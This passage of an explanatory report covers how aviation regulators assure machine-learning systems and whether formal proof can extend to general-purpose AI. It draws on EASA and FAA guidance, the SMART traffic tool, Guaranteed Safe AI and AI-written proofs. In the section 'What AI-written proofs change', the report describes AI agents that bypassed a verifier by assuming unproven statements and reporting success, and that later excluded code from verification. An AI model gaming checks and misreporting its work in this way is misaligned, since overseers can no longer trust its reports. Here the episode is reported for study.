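| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | guidance, published March 2024 |
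| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | draft, published June 2026 |
| EASA rulemaking proposal NPA 2025-07 | proposal, published November 2025 |
| FAA roadmap for AI safety assurance | strategy, published 2024 |
| SAE and EUROCAE standard ARP6983/ED-324 | draft, due 31 December 2026 |

EASA's concept papers are the most detailed. They sort applications by how much the human still does. At Level 1 the AI assists a person, at Level 2 it acts under human oversight, and at Level 3 it may act with little or no human involvement. These levels are separate from the software levels A to D. Issue 02 covers AI Levels 1 and 2. Proposed Issue 03 (EASA, 2026), which was open for comment until August, adds Level 3 and further techniques such as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

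The central idea is "learning assurance". Since engineers cannot trace the weights, they have to document and check the process that produced them: where the data came from, whether it represents the conditions of use, how training went, and how the model performs on data not used in training. One objective, LM-04, is to set a measurable limit on how much worse the model may perform on new data. This limit usually applies to average performance, so a model can meet it and still give a badly wrong answer in a particular encounter.

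Aviation regulators have no general requirement for formal proof. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA is exploring formal methods and runtime monitors as acceptable ways to meet its objectives. In its September 2026 paper, EASA suggests that authorities ask applicants how they verified the model's performance and robustness, and leaves the choice of method to the applicant.

The rulemaking proposal is meant to turn this guidance into formal specifications. EASA wrote the proposal in response to the EU's AI Act and describes it as a framework that could later extend to other areas of aviation. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026, but EASA's September list of its recent work on AI includes only the first.

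The restrictions matter more for collision avoidance than the objectives. Bezzecchi and colleagues quote EASA as saying that it will at first accept no machine-learning component that includes software at level A or B. It will also accept only networks fully trained before the flight on labelled examples.

### A predictor for worn bearings

The clearest official case for formal proof comes from a project that EASA ran with Collins Aerospace, a large maker of aircraft equipment. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* summarises the project's April 2023 report, *Formal Methods Use for Learning Assurance*, which found that formal methods can assess whether a model is stable, robust and compliant with its intended behaviour, and that this can help meet a set of key objectives in the concept paper. Collins Aerospace (2023) went a little further in its own slides, describing formal methods as a proposed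 "anticipated means of compliance", EASA's term for evidence it expects to be able to accept.

The example network estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings from sensor readings. Maintenance staff on the ground use the estimate to decide when to replace a bearing. If the estimate is too low, they replace a good bearing too early, and if it is too high, they may leave a worn one in service.

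Collins has also given the verification competition three networks of this kind, with three kinds of property:

- Robustness: if a few readings change by a limited percentage, the estimate changes only a little.
- Monotonicity: if readings that indicate wear get worse, the estimated life does not rise.
- If-then: if the readings lie in given ranges, the estimate lies in a given range.

The last two resemble requirements an engineer would write under DO-178C. A mechanic could read "more wear never means more life" and agree or object, but couldn't do that with a list of weights. Ladner and colleagues report that several tools settled all 62 cases in the set in 2026.

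The method works on an industrial network, but an easy one, and each proof covers only a limited range of readings. The summary of ForMuLA also lists scalability as the main obstacle, and the report recommends no particular tool. ForMuLA's results became an input to MLEAP, a larger EASA research project on how to approve machine learning.

### The FAA's case-by-case approach

The FAA has chosen to learn from individual applications before it writes general rules. Its roadmap sets out principles instead of detailed requirements. The FAA wants applicants to use the existing safety process wherever it works and to start with functions whose failure does little harm. At first, it will approve only networks that stop learning before they enter service. It also warns against treating AI as if it were a person, because responsibility has to stay with the designers.

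Collins Aerospace supplied one of the first cases, a small network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. It replaces an algorithm that needed much more computation. Researchers tried to replace the ACAS Xu table for much the same reason. The software is level D because a poor recommendation wastes fuel and the pilot can ignore it. Collins described the network, its training data and the conditions in which it should work, and submitted test results. The FAA then approved a document that explains how this evidence can satisfy the rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues mention no formal proof among the evidence.

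In meetings with industry, the FAA has also listed characteristics for which it expects applicants to set requirements and provide evidence. They include the expected error, the range of inputs that the data covers, and sensitivity, which is how much the output changes when the input changes slightly. A robustness verifier calculates a strict limit on sensitivity. An applicant could therefore submit a proof as evidence, but the FAA has not required one.

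The FAA funds research on harder cases. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026), a report from its technical centre, concerns a level A system that lines an aircraft up with the runway. This research does not change what the FAA accepts.

### The joint standard

SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE have been working on a common standard since 2019, and both regulators take part. A common standard would spare manufacturers from proving the same thing twice under different rules. The slides *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025) give June 2026 as the target date and report about 1,800 comments from the first ballot. The committee missed that date, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* now lists the document as a draft due on 31 December 2026, with a volume of worked examples to follow in mid-2027.

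According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA objects that the draft concentrates on the development process, whereas the FAA wants evidence about the finished network. Formal verification suits the FAA's position well because a verifier examines the finished weights and requires no information about how they were produced.

The first edition covers software only up to level C, because the committee could not agree on guidance for levels A and B. Bad advice from a collision-avoidance network could steer two aircraft into each other, so such a network seems unlikely to stay at level C on its own. One possible route is to pair a level C network with a level A runtime monitor, which the general standard for aircraft systems permits if the two are sufficiently independent.

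A proof that a network never leaves its control envelope would not currently be enough for regulators to approve it as the sole source of collision-avoidance advice. This is partly because regulators are cautious about a new technology, and partly because a better verifier would not solve problems such as data quality and sensor error.

### An AI tool for planning traffic

AI has entered air traffic management on the ground, in a role where the question of "no collision" hardly arises. In June 2026 the FAA awarded Air Space Intelligence a 12-year, $875 million contract for a new data platform for the FAA's command centre and for SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories), which uses the platform's data to suggest routes and schedules.

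The FAA's contract announcement, *MODERN SKIES* (2026), describes a tool that predicts where traffic will exceed capacity and coordinates routes and departure times before aircraft take off. BigGo Finance's *FAA Takes $875 Million AI Route Tool to All 22 Centers* (2026) reports that specialists in Washington check the tool's suggestions and local controllers decide whether to accept them. Controllers remain responsible for separating aircraft, according to FLYING magazine.

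The word "conflict" causes some confusion here. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy, quoted in AeroXplorer's *The US Is Building an AI Brain for Its Skies*, said a controller would get a notice up to two hours before a conflict and could then change a flight path slightly. The notice is a suggestion made long before two aircraft are close, and the controllers' own work and the onboard system still come after it.

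SMART went into use around Washington on 21 September, and the FAA extended it to all 22 of its en-route control centres on 10 November. By then it had helped reroute 180 flights. On average, each of them took about 10 minutes less and burned almost 80 gallons less fuel.

The controllers' union says the FAA did not consult it on the design, testing or introduction of the tool. Twenty-five members of Congress asked for a pause, and House Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, to review the rollout. OPB's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026) reports that sceptics wonder whether a technology that helps airline dispatchers can scale up to the whole country. Critics cited in Rose's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026) say the tool leaves bigger problems with air traffic control unsolved. According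 to Graham's *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* (2026), Representative Don Beyer of Virginia also had doubts, but a conversation with the head of the FAA eased some of his worries.

Phillip Buckendorf, who runs Air Space Intelligence, says the technology is commercially proven and points to the airlines that already use it. His company told E&E News (*How the FAA wants to use artificial intelligence*) that the tool would not take over the second-by-second decisions that keep flights safe. The heads of Delta and American Airlines support it.

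Little of this is evidence about safety. The figures from the Washington trial concern time and fuel. In its June announcement, the FAA gave no test results, named no assurance standard such as DO-278A (the counterpart of DO-178C for ground systems), and did not explain what kind of model SMART uses. Even if none of the 180 reroutings caused a problem, we could conclude from the 3/n rule, with 95 per cent confidence, only that fewer than one in 60 reroutings causes one.

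The case for SMART's safety therefore rests mainly on the people who can reject its suggestions. That is reasonable for a planning tool if they have the time and information to judge them. EASA warns in its September paper that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough without a workable role and training, so the union's complaint concerns safety as well as labour relations. A poor plan could also send too many aircraft through one sector and leave its controllers with more traffic to separate. A simple program could check each plan against the sectors' capacity limits before anyone acts on it, and would be far easier to verify than SMART.

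## Whether the method extends to general-purpose AI

Some researchers hope to give far more capable AI systems the kind of guarantee that exists for the safe regions of ACAS X. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) describe what this would take in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Their co-authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, as well as Sanjit Seshia, who co-wrote *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, and Clark Barrett, who helped develop Reluplex.

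The guarantee has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the AI meets the specification in that model. The verifier may produce a proof or an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

The VerticalCAS proof already fits this scheme. Its world model is the equations of motion, its specification is a distance, and its verifier includes ReluVal.

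A proof of this kind is only as reliable as its world model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest allowing for errors in the model. If it is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a system proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With one step per second and an ε of one in a thousand, this lower bound is about 94 per cent for a one-minute encounter. To guarantee a risk below one in a billion for the same encounter, ε has to be below about one in 60 billion, a bound that only evidence about the world can support.

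Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, make the stronger claim that proof is the only way to guarantee that AI stays under control. They argue that no AI, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem, and that checking a proof takes little computation. People could therefore let an untrusted AI design a system and prove it safe, and rely only on the small program that checks the proof. Where no proof exists, Tegmark and Omohundro expect hostile AI to find the weak points. They want computer chips, drones and DNA synthesisers to run only jobs that come with a proof of safety. They also expect most of the software people finally deploy to be ordinary code, because neural networks look too messy to verify. AI would discover the algorithms and then rewrite them in this form.

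The argument about checking is sound, and Marabou's certificates already work this way. The word "only" is also hard to dispute if a guarantee means mathematical certainty. But critics dispute whether proof can provide that certainty about the world.

### Software and advice in place of aircraft

| | Avoiding a collision | Writing software | Advising people |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | equations of motion, limits on acceleration | meaning of the programming language, permitted inputs, what an attacker can do | how people will use the advice and what will follow |
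| Specification | 500 feet horizontally or 100 feet vertically | the required output for every input | no harm |
| Verifier | ReluVal, Marabou and similar tools | program verifiers such as Dafny | none |

Software is the closer match because a programming language can have an exact definition. The world model can then be nearly perfect, as long as the question is only about what happens inside the computer. Sometimes the specification is exact too. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of an AI that translates programs from C into Rust. The Rust program has to do the same as the C program for every permitted input, so the C program serves as the specification. For a program written from scratch, somebody has to write down what it should do.

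Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Proving this would require a model of the world, a specification of harm and a verifier, and none of the three is available. Whether advice does harm depends on countless facts about the person and the world, and people disagree about what counts as harm. One could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but nobody can reliably read beliefs out of a network. A simpler stand-in for harm, such as a list of forbidden topics, may match people's judgement in ordinary conversations but fail once a capable system optimises against it. Zhang and colleagues could certify only narrow properties of GPT-2, which is far smaller than current models.

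Their medical example has the same gap. The specification is that a diagnostic AI diagnoses diseases precisely and recommends effective treatment, and the world model is "a model of the human body". This describes the task well, but a verifier needs something as exact as "100 feet".

To avoid predicting people, Dalrymple and colleagues propose a world model that allows each person a set of possible behaviours. The aircraft proofs model the intruder this way, and they fail if the intruder is free enough to chase the own aircraft. Similarly, if the model lets people do anything with an AI adviser's answer, harm could follow almost any answer, so no useful adviser could be proved safe. If the engineer narrows the set of behaviours, the proof again depends on an accurate model of people.

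### The objections

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. In his example, engineers proved that bugs would not make the Mars rover Perseverance's landing software fail, but the proof did not cover the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and an analysis he cites attributes about 20 per cent of the risk to programming, so perfect software would still leave about 80 per cent of it.

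The ACAS X theorem has the same limit, but it still exposed dangerous advisories, because a few simple equations model aircraft well. Dickson's second objection is that most of the dangers people fear from AI involve things nobody can model nearly so well. Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless would require predicting what a new virus does in a human body over several years. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* compares the demand to a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

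Even a perfect model needs a starting state. For two aircraft, that means a few positions and speeds, which sensors measure fairly well. For a person, it might mean the state of the brain, and in 2024 a map of one millionth of a human brain required 1.4 petabytes. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a perfect model of physics would not be enough, since whether a molecule is poisonous also depends on the state of human cells. They propose to infer such facts from data, with cautious allowance for uncertainty, which is reasonable but makes the guarantee depend partly on statistics.

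Dickson also asks how the owner of a DNA synthesiser would know that a proof describes the actual machine. Its wiring may differ from the design, or it may contain a back door. Checking is even harder for someone using a chatbot over the internet, because they cannot tell which system is answering. Aviation regulators at least know who built the flight computer and require tests on it. Dickson expects that AI would need continuous physical inspection, which AI companies are unlikely to accept.

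Dickson expects AI itself to help with proving, but doubts that it will build the missing models in time. Experts have already spent millions of hours on them, and AI at the level of a human expert would only add more experts. AI has since become much better at proving, where he already expected it to help.

### Narrower properties and checked outputs

A commenter on Dickson's essay replied that the actual proposals are more modest. Dalrymple and colleagues mention a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials. Neither requires a simulated body. The synthesiser could compare every order with a list of forbidden sequences, and a proof would show that no order bypasses this check.

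This answers the objection about biology by changing the property to be proved. The proof covers only the pathogens on the list, so a newly designed virus that resembles none of them would still get through. Julian and colleagues made the same compromise when they relaxed their VerticalCAS property, but they could say exactly which encounters they had excluded, whereas nobody can list the dangerous sequences that are missing here. The question about the machine in the room also remains. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest sensors that detect tampering and erase the device's secret keys, but this still requires trusting the sensors.

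The other main reply is to verify what the AI produces rather than the AI itself. This works with a model of any size, much as a runtime monitor works with any network. It suits code, designs and plans, which people can check before they use them. It does not help with advice, because a checker can read a whole answer and still not know what will happen when someone follows it, whatever the size of the network.

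Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that adequate world models must be possible, because the most worrying scenarios involve an AI that reliably carries out complicated plans, and it could not do so without an accurate picture of the world. The argument has some force, but an AI that wants to cause harm needs only one plan that works and can correct course along the way, whereas a proof has to cover every plan in advance, using a model that people can inspect. Their stronger argument is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit.

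### The British programme changes course

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on this idea since mid-2024 through Safeguarded AI, a programme David Dalrymple designed. The programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, in order to persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks its actions.

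In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that the agency had cancelled the part of the programme that would have trained specialised AI because he expected fast-improving general models to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. The £18 million set aside for that part went to software tools for writing and checking proofs.

The second change is to the programme's goal. Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, writes in *Safeguarded AI* (2026) that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme therefore focuses on making society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. There is a precedent in a US military research programme, where verified software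 components withstood sustained attacks by hired testers, including on a crewed helicopter.

The programme, which runs until the end of 2027, still covers controllers that contain neural networks, but its first goal is now to use AI to produce verified software (the middle column of the table). Ammann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, so part of the funding goes to tools that help people write and audit them.

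### What AI-written proofs change

Proving software correct used to take experts years, but AI models have greatly reduced that work within about two years. On the test set *VERINA*, OpenAI's model o3 wrote correct code for 72.6 per cent of the tasks but a valid proof for only 4.9 per cent. Scores have risen quickly for Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. In DafnyBench, a standard test, the model must restore hints that the verifier needs and that have been removed. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that the best model's score on this test rose from about 68 to about 89 per cent. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) reports 92.7 per cent for a system that repairs its own failed attempts.

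Writing both the program and the proof is harder than writing the proof alone, and the success rate depends on the language. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) reports success rates of 82 per cent in Dafny, 44 per cent in Verus, a verifier for Rust, and 27 per cent in the proof assistant Lean. Whole projects are harder still, because a change in one file can break a proof in another. In *Vero* (2026), Ye, Lou and colleagues gave agents 43 projects with 2,705 specifications in total. The best agent completed 27 projects but proved no specifications in the hardest ones.

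*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes the most relevant experiment, in which AI agents wrote security software in SPARK, a version of the language Ada designed for verification. The software includes encryption methods, secure connections and a chat program. It runs to 77,700 lines, of which people wrote about 1,800. A human supervisor set the direction but wrote none of the agents' code or proofs. The verifier, GNATprove, proved all 49,280 statements it had to check.

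For most of the collection, the agents proved only that the program will not crash, overflow or read memory it should not. For a few components, such as standard hash functions and the AES cipher, they proved that the code computes the right result. They did not prove that communication is secure under any protocol.

Serious mistakes therefore passed every proof. SSH, the usual protocol for logging in to a remote computer, derives its keys by hashing four values in a fixed order:

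K, H, X, session identifier.

The agent's program used the order K, X, H, session identifier. When Philipp connected it to OpenSSH, an independent implementation, the connection appeared to work at first because the opening exchange depends only on H, but the first encrypted message failed. Two copies of the agent's program would have communicated without this problem. The proofs did not reveal the mistake because no specification included the order.

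Another mistake affected FrodoKEM, an encryption method designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. The program packed two bits into each number, which is correct only for the smallest version of FrodoKEM. Official test values for the larger versions exposed the mistake.

The agents also bypassed the verifier. When one could not prove some statements, it inserted a command that tells GNATprove to assume them, and reported success. After Philipp noticed and forbade this, the agent excluded parts of the code from verification. An automatic ban on such exclusions would not work, because some code, such as the part that communicates with the network, has to stay outside the proof.

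Philipp estimates that supervising the agents took between a twentieth and a fortieth of the time comparable work by hand would take. The estimate rests on a single comparison, for FrodoKEM, of about six hours of supervision with six weeks of work by a junior developer. The true saving may be quite different, but even a fivefold saving would make proof practical for much more software.

A verifier can also accept most programs while proving little about them. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 solve short programming tasks in Dafny, using a published method. On one set the verifier accepted 99.1 per cent of the programs. But 94.7 per cent of the accepted programs contained no statement of what the result should be, so the verifier had checked things such as whether the program ever stops. Only 1.9 per cent referred to a separately written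 specification.

Requiring a verified program to refer to a specification does not ensure that the program is correct, because the specification may be too weak. Suppose a program should return the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only that the result be at least zero. A program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 would pass. In Vempaty and colleagues' own system, every verified program had to refer to a specification, but 11 to 15 per cent of the programs still failed hidden tests.

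AI can find some bad specifications. Ye and colleagues had people review every specification in *Vero*, then had agents try to prove that a specification was impossible to satisfy or that the reference program broke it. The agents found several errors that the reviewers had missed. This method works when a specification contradicts itself or the reference program, but it would not have caught the SSH mistake, which involved something the specification left out. Philipp suggests that standards bodies publish their standards in a form that verifiers can read, so that a wrong order of values would make a proof fail.

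Making proofs easier to produce removes one bottleneck and makes the specification and the world model more important. This could help considerably with collision avoidance, where both already exist in usable form and much of the effort went into proofs like those for ACAS X. For a general-purpose assistant, such proofs cover the software it writes but little else that it does.

### Proofs that use an understanding of the network

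The remaining option is to prove something about the AI model itself. Running it on a grid of inputs, as Bak and Tran did with the ACAS Xu networks, is impractical because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ texts of just ten tokens. A proof that doesn't check every input would have to use some knowledge of how the model works.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tested this on 151 very small transformers in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). Each transformer receives four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and must output the largest. Trying all 16.8 million inputs takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations and shows that the models are right 99.92 per cent of the time on average.

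The researchers then worked out how the models find the largest number. A model's attention to a number grows about 3.4-fold with each step up in size, and the model copies the number it attends to most. The proof therefore only needs to examine inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. It takes about 2²⁵ operations, four million times fewer, and guarantees an average accuracy of 95.3 per cent. An even shorter proof, with about 2²¹ operations, guarantees only 70.2 per cent.

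The guarantees weaken because the explanation leaves out small, irregular contributions that look like noise. A proof has to hold even if they combine in the worst possible way. Suppose the right answer leads by 5 points and ten unexplained parts of the network can each add or subtract up to 1. In practice they mostly cancel and change the lead by about 2, but the proof fails because in the worst case they reduce it by 10, which is more than the lead.

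These guarantees are also about an average and do not identify the inputs on which the model fails, whereas "no collision" allows no failures. The proof also needs a formula for the right answer, which is easy to write when the task is to find the largest of four numbers.

People had to devise these proofs by hand for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) proposes a way to generate them automatically. A crosscoder is a second network that describes what happens in all layers of a model as a combination of simpler features. The proof follows the description through the model and adds up the errors:

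error after a layer ≤ K · (error before it) + new error,

where K is the most by which the layer can magnify a difference. If K is 3 and each layer adds an error of 0.1, the limit after ten layers is nearly 3,000. The method gave a meaningful bound for single layers of a small language model that writes children's stories, but for the whole model the bound was too loose to guarantee anything.
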